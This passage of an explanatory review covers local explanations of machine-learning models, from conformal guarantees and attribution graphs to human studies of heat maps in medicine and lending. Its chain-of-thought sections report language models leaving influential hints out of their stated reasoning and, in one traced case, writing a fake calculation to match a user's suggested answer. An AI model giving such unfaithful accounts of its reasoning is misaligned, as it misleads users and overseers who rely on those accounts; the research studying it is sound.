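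A stronger guarantee would be that the label stays the same whatever fills the rest of the image. The reader would then know exactly which inputs the explanation covers and that it is right about all of them. Günther and colleagues show the value of such a guarantee. An anchor with 100 percent precision is informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth, but an anchor with 99 percent precision is not.

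Strong guarantees are hard to compute. For a linear model, one can work out how far each feature could push the score towards another label, then fix the features that could push it furthest until the rest cannot change the outcome. No such shortcut is known for neural networks. Even with a fixed blank background, finding the smallest sufficient set of pixels is intractable in general, so ReX only approximates it. In 2024 Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz found that explaining a single decision can be harder than explaining the model as a whole. Under standard assumptions about computation, finding a small set of features that is sufficient for one input is harder for decision trees and neural networks than finding one that is sufficient for every input, but it is easier for linear models.

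### Statistical guarantees

Alkhatib and Lowry aim for a guarantee that holds for most images instead of all of them. Their method uses the scores that an existing explainer gives to superpixels. For each photograph in a calibration set, it finds the highest threshold at which the superpixels scoring above it still produce the original label. It then picks a threshold low enough for 95 percent of those photographs and applies it to new ones. This technique, called conformal prediction, assumes that the new photographs come from the same source as the calibration set.

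They tested it on ResNet-50 classifiers with several explainers, including Kernel SHAP and FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values in a single pass. These results, in percentages, are for five data sets with superpixels and a target of 95 percent.

| Data set | Image kept, Kernel SHAP | Image kept, FastSHAP | Same label, FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 94.5 | 24.4 | 93.0 |
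| Dogs and cats | 95.5 | 36.1 | 94.9 |
| Imagenette | 95.5 | 36.7 | 96.0 |
| Pets | 95.9 | 56.6 | 90.5 |
| Flowers | 95.7 | 94.8 | 92.7 |

A guarantee is of little use if the explanation is nearly the whole photograph. Kernel SHAP looks even worse given the spread of its results. On the animal photographs, it kept an average share of 0.945 of the image, with a standard deviation of 0.228, the largest possible for that average. This means the method kept practically the entire image about 95 percent of the time and practically nothing otherwise. The figures for the other four data sets follow the same pattern.

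FastSHAP was much more useful on animals, where a quarter of the image was usually enough, than on flowers, where it kept nearly everything. Distinguishing 102 kinds of flower may require more of the picture than distinguishing ten kinds of animal. But the flower classifier also had only 1,020 training images, so it may have been less robust to missing parts.

The last column shows a gap in the guarantee. On pets, the label stayed the same only 90.5 percent of the time, and with 936 calibration images and 2,733 test images, chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall of 4.5 points. Alkhatib and Lowry prove a limit on how often the method leaves out something the model needs, but they do not rule out that it keeps something that changes the label. A cat's face may be enough for the label "Siamese", but a lower threshold also includes part of the sofa, and the extra pixels can make the network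 predict another breed. A user can avoid this problem by running the model on the final selection and discarding the explanation if the label has changed.

### Training a model to handle missing parts

Most of these tests and guarantees depend on how a model reacts to incomplete inputs, so another fix is to train the model on such inputs. Developers can blank out random patches or words during training and keep the correct labels. The model then learns to make the best guess from what remains, and incomplete inputs are no longer unusual for it. Transformers suit this approach because they process an image as a list of patches, so developers can leave some out without choosing a colour to fill the gap.

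Training of this kind makes deletion tests easier to interpret, but it requires changing the accurate model. An explanation of the retrained network may not be true of the old one, so the developers have to check whether accuracy has suffered and deploy the new version. Making a model better at handling gaps also worsens occlusion's problem with duplicated evidence. If the model can recognize a cardinal from either the crest or the beak, its output barely changes when one of them is missing.

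## Can a local explanation show how a decision was reached, and not only which inputs mattered?

Suppose a network labels a photograph "husky", and a faithful heat map highlights the dog's head. The map shows that the head mattered, but not how the network used it. The network might check that the ears, eyes and muzzle are in the right places. It might count patches of grey and white fur and ignore their arrangement, as BagNet does. Or it might respond only to blue eyes, a poor rule because many huskies have brown ones. If covering the head lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.9 to 0.1 under all three rules, occlusion gives the head the same score of 0.8 each time.

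Mohseni and colleagues object that post hoc methods explain why a network reached a decision but not how. A finer map of the inputs that mattered might single out an animal's eyes, but it could not show whether the network checked the arrangement of the head's parts or only detected fur. To test this, an investigator could cut the head into squares, shuffle them and run the network again. If the label stays the same, the network was probably not checking the arrangement.

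Mohseni and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people can work out roughly how a model operates from explanations of many single decisions. But this approach only rules out computations that would have produced different outputs. Learning more requires either an account of the steps from the model itself or examining its internals.

### Explanations in words

A sentence can describe a step that a heat map cannot, such as "the eyes are blue, so it is a husky". In 2016 Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to write such sentences about photographs of birds. The training rewarded sentences that fitted the picture and distinguished the species from others. It did not require them to mention the features the classifier had used, so a sentence could describe the bird accurately and still give the wrong reason for the classification.

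For text, Luo and colleagues describe a stricter design with two networks. A selector marks each word of a review with a one or a zero, and a predictor receives only the words marked with a one. If the selector passes on "the hop smell was excellent" from a beer review, those words are certainly all the predictor received. But the design shows no more than a heat map does about how the predictor used them. The selection can also leak information, because the selector processes the whole review. It could learn to pass on a comma for bad reviews and a full stop for good ones.

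Modern language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the model computes each new word from the words before it, this text can be part of the computation. If a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing out steps, the text has to contain some of the intermediate results. On easier problems, the model may reach its answer in a different way from the one it writes down.

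Researchers can test written reasoning by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model's answer changes from C to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues examined 426 explanations for answers influenced by such biases, and only one mentioned the bias. Newer models trained to reason at length did better. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply a result of brevity.

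These numbers show that written reasoning often leaves out a cause, even one that is a plain sentence in the prompt. The 75 and 61 percent rates of unfaithfulness can't be generalized to all written reasoning, because the researchers chose questions on which a hint could replace the reasoning.

Another test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer to an altered question. If a model writes that it rejected a loan because of low income, the reader should expect a higher income to change the result. In 2026 Harry Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 language models with about 7,000 altered questions, using other language models as the readers. The readers made between 11 and 37 percent fewer wrong predictions when they saw the explanations. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were badly misleading.

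Written reasoning therefore contains some information about what would change a decision. But a reader can predict an answer correctly without knowing how the model computed it, so even perfect predictions would not show that the model followed the written steps.

### From units to features

Researchers first traced such steps in image networks. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues studied how an Inception network recognizes dogs' heads. Some units responded to heads facing left and others to heads facing right. The two groups suppressed each other over several layers, and later units responded to heads facing either way. This comes much closer than a heat map to showing how the network processes a head.

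The same study found that the network built a car detector from windows above and wheels below, then spread the result over units that mainly detected dogs. A unit with unrelated roles has no single meaning, so a diagram of the network's units can be unreadable even when every connection in it is correct.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem in language models by replacing the units with features, which are learned components that often respond to one recognizable concept. Their method draws an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output word.

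1. **Train a replacement model.** A transformer has attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The researchers train a separate network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with features. A penalty keeps most features inactive at any one time. The researchers then name features by looking at texts that activate them.
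2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They run the original model and copy its attention patterns, which set how much each word draws on the others. They also add error terms to make up the difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitation.
3. **Draw the graph.** Its nodes are the input words, the active features, the error terms and the possible output words. Its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones.
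4. **Prune it.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, and people group related features together.
5. **Intervene.** The researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

A feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

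$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

In the graph, the edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.2. The sums are exact because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

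With the error terms, the replacement also reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error terms make up for whatever the features miss.

### Two traced decisions

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using a replacement model with 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

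The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the original model gave the specific new answer that the graph predicted.

A medical example is closer to the decisions people usually want explained. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. A heat map could have shown that the pregnancy and the blood pressure mattered. The graph also showed that these details activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition the prompt never named, and that those features led to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested decreased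 appetite instead, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented.

### Comparing written steps with traced ones

Attribution graphs also let researchers compare a model's written account with its internal steps. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other retrieved the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a correct method but not the one shown in the graph.

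In a harder case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It could not calculate the cosine directly, but a person suggested in the prompt that the final answer was 4. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. Changing the suggested answer changed the written reasoning to match. On a problem that required the square root of 64, the graph showed a real calculation, and the model wrote 8 whatever answer the person suggested.

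Written reasoning can describe the real steps, but a reader may not be able to tell from the text when it does. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) tries to automate part of the comparison by drawing a graph for each written step and looking for patterns that distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. This could catch mistakes, but not necessarily the problem in the addition example, where every written step was correct.

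### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that the cases they published are successes and show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Without error terms, the replacement is a rather rough copy. In an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement chose the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50 percent of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was very confident, so the rate across all prompts was probably higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a small set of prompts for one kind of task.

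Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the input words rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than error terms. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues' graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* reported 0.617 and 0.902 for an improved transcoder, averaged over 100 prompts. These figures come from different models and prompts, so they don't measure progress, but in both cases nearly two fifths of the influence on the output started at error terms that nobody could interpret.

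Making a graph small enough to read removes still more. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Pruning it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes a similar problem with an earlier method from Samuel Marks and colleagues. That method's interpreted circuits had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the circuit performed as well as the whole model.

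The graphs leave out some of what a reader would most want to see. They take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model had picked up the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had recognized that option as correct. This matters for text classification because a prompted language model often has to choose from a list of labels in the same way.

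Like other surrogates, the replacement model may reach the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Some other checks were easier to pass than they look, because Lindsey and colleagues held certain activations at their altered values, which guaranteed that some effects on other features would agree with the graph. They therefore put more weight on changes in the model's final output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

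Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint report by researchers at five organizations, several of which had repeated the work on smaller open models and reproduced many of the original findings. In it, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen write that error terms often block the important paths. They also describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. The graphs instead show what look like entries in a lookup table, so even a successful trace may describe the steps in the wrong terms.

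### Descriptions of a model's internal state

Reading a graph takes expertise, but a newer method produces explanations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model. The first writes a description of the original model's activations, the list of numbers that represents its internal state at one layer. The second tries to recover those numbers from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

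The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted the edit into a change in the model's activations. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the edit.

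However, many details in the descriptions were false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several words and confirming them with another method.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem goes beyond false details, because a description can contain enough information to identify an internal state without correctly describing what that state does. Someone asked to fetch "the key with the red tag" can find it without learning which door it opens. Šekrst and Geld accept that the successful edits show some connection between the descriptions and the model's behaviour, but the edits don't show that each sentence is true. Each description also covers only one layer, about two thirds of the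 way through the network, so even an accurate one would be more like a snapshot than an account of the steps.

### Tracing image models

Researchers have also begun to apply replacement models to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that answers questions about pictures, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP layers in an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. On 512 prompts, the replacement model produced much the same pictures as the original, with differences in fine detail.

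Such details might not matter in a generated picture, but they could decide which bird species a classifier chooses. Neither project traces an ordinary photograph classifier, so the 2020 work on dog heads is still more relevant to the husky example. But that work describes how part of a network works in general, and someone would still have to show that the same units produced the label for this photograph.

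### Which questions each account answers, and at what cost

The table compares how well each account answers the three questions one can ask about a decision.

| Account | What mattered? | What would have changed the outcome? | How? | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Yes, if faithful | Only for the changes tested | No | Usually seconds to minutes |
| Counterfactual | In part | Yes, for one change | No | A search for each input |
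| Written reasoning | Often incomplete | To some extent | Sometimes, but hard to verify | A little extra text |
| Description of internal state | Broad themes | Only with further experiments | One point along the way | Two extra models to train, then a short text |
| Attribution graph | Yes, with gaps | Yes, after interventions | In part, on some prompts | A replacement to train, then hours for each prompt |

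Attribution graphs are a partial exception to the objection that post hoc methods cannot show how a model reached a decision. In the best cases, they identify an intermediate step that researchers can confirm by changing it. Gao, Meng and colleagues argue that methods based on interventions are more faithful locally than other post hoc methods, but produce detailed results that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

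The main practical obstacle is the human work required. Lindsey and colleagues write that the overall picture in a successful graph is usually clear within one to two hours, not counting further checks. Anthropic puts the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of related features. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that the resulting graphs averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, but on only two examples about capital cities.

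Each graph takes an expert one to two hours, so a hospital that wanted graphs for 100 decisions a day would need 100 to 200 hours of expert time daily. If the success rate were the same as for Lindsey and colleagues' prompts, about 25 of those graphs would give a satisfying answer.

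## Do local explanations help people judge a decision?

Even a faithful explanation can be useless to its reader. A doctor may not know what a highlighted patch of lung means, or may take the highlighting as a sign of careful analysis. In studies with people, explanations have helped most when participants were checking a model for a visible flaw they already suspected, and much less when they had to decide whether to accept a single prediction.

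### Spotting a bad model

The best-known success of local explanations comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. It describes a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies, trained on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

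In a test of LIME, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs. The number who trusted it fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

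This is a big change, but the study had no comparison group. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations, and the two mistakes were already a strong hint. Reliance on snow is also an unusually easy flaw to find, because snow covers a large, visible area that superpixels can pick out.

Later studies were less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people rated whether dog-breed classifiers were ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Each saw one of three kinds of gradient heat map. With the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second classifier's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly,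 but mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, and heat maps are most needed when the labels look right.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group that saw no explanations. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned only some of them about possible flaws. Besides heat maps, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that somebody has named in advance, and a method that finds the most influential training examples. These are the median ratings on the same five-point scale:

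| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps lowered people's rating of the flawed model by a point; without them, people rated it as highly as the sound one. The lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, so people hesitated without rejecting the model. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly turned against it. TCAV suits cases where people have been warned, because someone has to suspect a concept before testing for it.

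Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer. Heat maps often highlighted a hospital tag on an X-ray even when the model did not rely on it, which could lead a careful reader to reject a sound model. When the flaw was a blurred background, none of the heat map methods revealed it reliably. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc methods may detect unknown flaws after all and proposes a score for comparing them, though a person would still have to notice what the score detects.

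### Predicting what a model will do

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its output. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could do this with models small enough to run by hand. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the responses of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

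Each participant received a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, and a logistic regression and a tiny neural network laid out as worksheets. Participants first worked out each model's yes-or-no answer from two to five made-up numbers, then said what it would be if one number changed slightly. For the second question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no space to redo them. The table gives the percentage of people who answered correctly.

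| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| Neural network | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

This confirms the usual ranking of the three models, but the scores are low even for the transparent ones. More than a third of people gave a wrong answer for the logistic regression, even with every step printed out. On the changed input, people's answers for the neural network were no better than guesses. Some people spent over 30 minutes on a network thousands of times smaller than any practical image classifier.

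Heat maps and word highlights are supposed to make such calculations unnecessary. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies that found little benefit from explanations. In 2018 Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed people heat maps from a model that answers questions about photographs, and the maps did not help them predict its answers. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation for a text classifier. None clearly improved people's predictions on new texts, and participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples.

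Arora and colleagues tried to design a study that gave explanations a better chance of helping. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which people do correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Participants guessed the classifier's label for each review, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the opinion of the hotel. During practice they saw highlights that updated as they typed, but they had none during the test.

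For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of those groups also saw the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each label.

| Explanation during practice | Labels guessed correctly (%) | Labels changed by editing in the test (%) | Average fall in BERT's confidence in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
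| None | 57.1 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Linear imitation | 60.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| Linear imitation and word list | 55.7 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved the guesses. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. The word list clearly helped with editing, but neither local method did.

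The imitation agreed with BERT on only 88 percent of reviews, so it is the kind of surrogate that Rudin calls a "summary of predictions". It was still more useful here than explanations designed to be accurate for each review, probably because people could apply the same words to the next review. But people can know which words sway a classifier without knowing which of its decisions are wrong.

Explanations in words have had similar results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers first saw only its answer to a related question, then also its explanation of that answer. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which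 could easily be chance.

The volunteers' comments help explain this. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. In other cases, a convincing but irrelevant detail led them to drop a correct guess. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

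Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. Part of the gain may have come from guessing more often, since the weaker model had scored below 50 percent on some yes-or-no questions without them. Even so, Harry Mayne and colleagues also used language models as readers to get the more favourable results on written explanations described earlier, and people might gain much less.

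### Deciding with a model's help

Most people who receive an explanation want to make a good decision about a patient, a loan or a review, rather than predict the model's output. The largest medical test, a randomized study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. They then saw model predictions for six more patients, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

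| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biases were crude. For instance, one model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as those showing low bone density. The clinicians still followed the predictions often enough to do much worse than they had alone.

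With the biased model, the heat maps appeared to raise the clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (before rounding), but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study does not rule out a useful effect. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have left the clinicians about four points below their unaided accuracy.

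*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study with similar results for an ordinary model. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the model's predictions and 88.5 percent with a heat map as well. The predictions improved accuracy significantly, but adding the heat map did not significantly improve it further. The neurosurgeons always saw the conditions in that order, so even the small extra gain might have come from practice.

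Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between tasks, but worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23. Whether the AI system gave explanations made no significant difference. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) likewise finds that explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing only the model's confidence. People preferred to have more explanations, but the extra information didn't improve their performance.

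Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included feedback, meaning that people saw the correct answer after each case. Teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Teams with both did better by 0.30, although the plausible range, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

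People plausibly need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations accompany mistakes. But none of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so those with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly. Many people who use explanations at work would also have to wait for feedback. A radiologist, for example, may not find out for months, if ever, whether a shadow was cancer.

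The most recent evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This result is exploratory, and systems that give explanations may differ in other ways from those that don't. A language model's explanation can also contain facts that help with the task. Someone who learns from it that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy may make a better decision without knowing more about how the model reached its answer.

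### Trust in right and wrong answers

A good explanation would help people accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. An explanation that only looks convincing can raise people's trust in both. When people accept answers they should have rejected, it is called over-reliance.

Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of yes-or-no cases. Its user accepts a share $r$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, and gives the opposite answer whenever they reject the model's. The user's accuracy is then

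$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w).$$

If a model is right 80 percent of the time, and a user accepts 70 percent of its right answers ($r = 0.7$) and 50 percent of its wrong ones ($w = 0.5$), the user is right 0.56 + 0.10 = 66 percent of the time. An explanation that raises both $r$ and $w$ by 0.1 would raise the user's accuracy to 0.64 + 0.08 = 72 percent, even though the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model were right only 30 percent of the time, the same increase in trust would lower the user's accuracy from 56 to 52 percent.

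An experiment that uses only an accurate model can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look helpful, which is why the biased model in the *JAMA* study was so important. Clinicians using the biased model were slightly more accurate with heat maps than without them, so the results don't suggest that the heat maps increased over-reliance. But the heat maps didn't reduce it enough either.

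The formula also shows how a team can do worse than its model. In the first example, the user would have been right 80 percent of the time by accepting every answer from the model. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which this happened on one task but not another. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, the AI system 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On photographs of birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate, the system 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. People who knew the subject well were apparently better at judging when to overrule the system.

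Telling people when a model tends to fail may therefore help more than explaining each prediction. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with an income-prediction task. Information about the AI system's performance improved people's results, and information about its strengths and weaknesses helped them match their trust to its reliability. A developer can gather such information by testing the model on different groups of cases, without explaining any single decision.

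### Transparent models against explained opaque ones

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) compared a transparent model with local explanations of a neural network. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. A quarter got no explanation. Another quarter saw a transparent model in the form of a table, which listed the points given for each of six facts and the total needed for approval. The rest learned that a neural network had made the decision, and saw either Shapley values or two counterfactuals. The two models were about equally accurate.

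John-Mathews then tested what people had learned, with two questions on each topic. These are the average numbers of correct answers:

| Topic | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts helped or hurt | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| What to change to get the loan | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen with other facts | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

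Shapley values were best at showing people what had mattered but hardly helped them work out what to change. This fits the earlier theorem that a feature's score may give no information about the effect of changing it. Common sense was a poor guide, since one of the right answers was to ask for a larger loan, and people without an explanation did worse than random guessing between the two options. People who saw Shapley values still felt better able to get the loan than people with no explanation, rating themselves 4.46 out of 7, compared with 3.97.

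Counterfactuals helped people see what to change. But on questions about other facts, people who saw them did worse than people who saw no explanation, perhaps because the counterfactuals focused their attention on the amount and length of the loan. The points table was the only explanation that improved results on all three topics.

This is good evidence for transparent models when a decision depends on six meaningful facts and transparency does not reduce accuracy. It is less informative about photographs, where John-Mathews accepts that a transparent model is not always possible.

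The hotel reviews allow a rougher comparison for text. The transparent classifier was 87.8 percent accurate and BERT 89.8 percent. After practicing with the transparent model's weights shown, people lowered its confidence in the test by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 points after practicing without them. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance. LIME and integrated gradients gave no clear benefit for BERT. Seeing the transparent model's weights did not make people better at guessing its labels. A review contains many weighted words, and few people can add up the weights by eye.

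### What the public prefers

In 2022 Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues reported a series of survey studies in which people valued interpretable AI, especially when the stakes were high. When they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they usually chose accuracy, and high stakes strengthened that preference too.

How much people value explanations also depends on the type of decision. In 2021 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues described two citizens' juries in England, whose members heard from experts before discussing the trade-off between accuracy and explanations. The jurors preferred accuracy for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke. For decisions outside medicine, such as screening job applicants, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy.

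These answers show what people value, but they depend on the assumptions that accuracy and interpretability conflict and that the explanation offered works. In the loan experiment, people overestimated how much they had learned from Shapley values. Someone who would give up two points of accuracy for an explanation might change their mind after learning that the explanation hardly helps anyone predict or correct the model.

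### Developers looking for errors

Most of the disappointing results concern people judging single cases or deciding whether to recommend a model, but developers use explanations differently. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* says that engineers typically want to understand a model's inner workings, for example to debug it, while clinicians care more about whether its outputs make clinical sense.

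A developer can look at hundreds of explanations, form a suspicion and test it by altering inputs or retraining the model. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer loses only a few hours. A doctor who has a single heat map for one patient can't do any of this, and a mistake may harm the patient.

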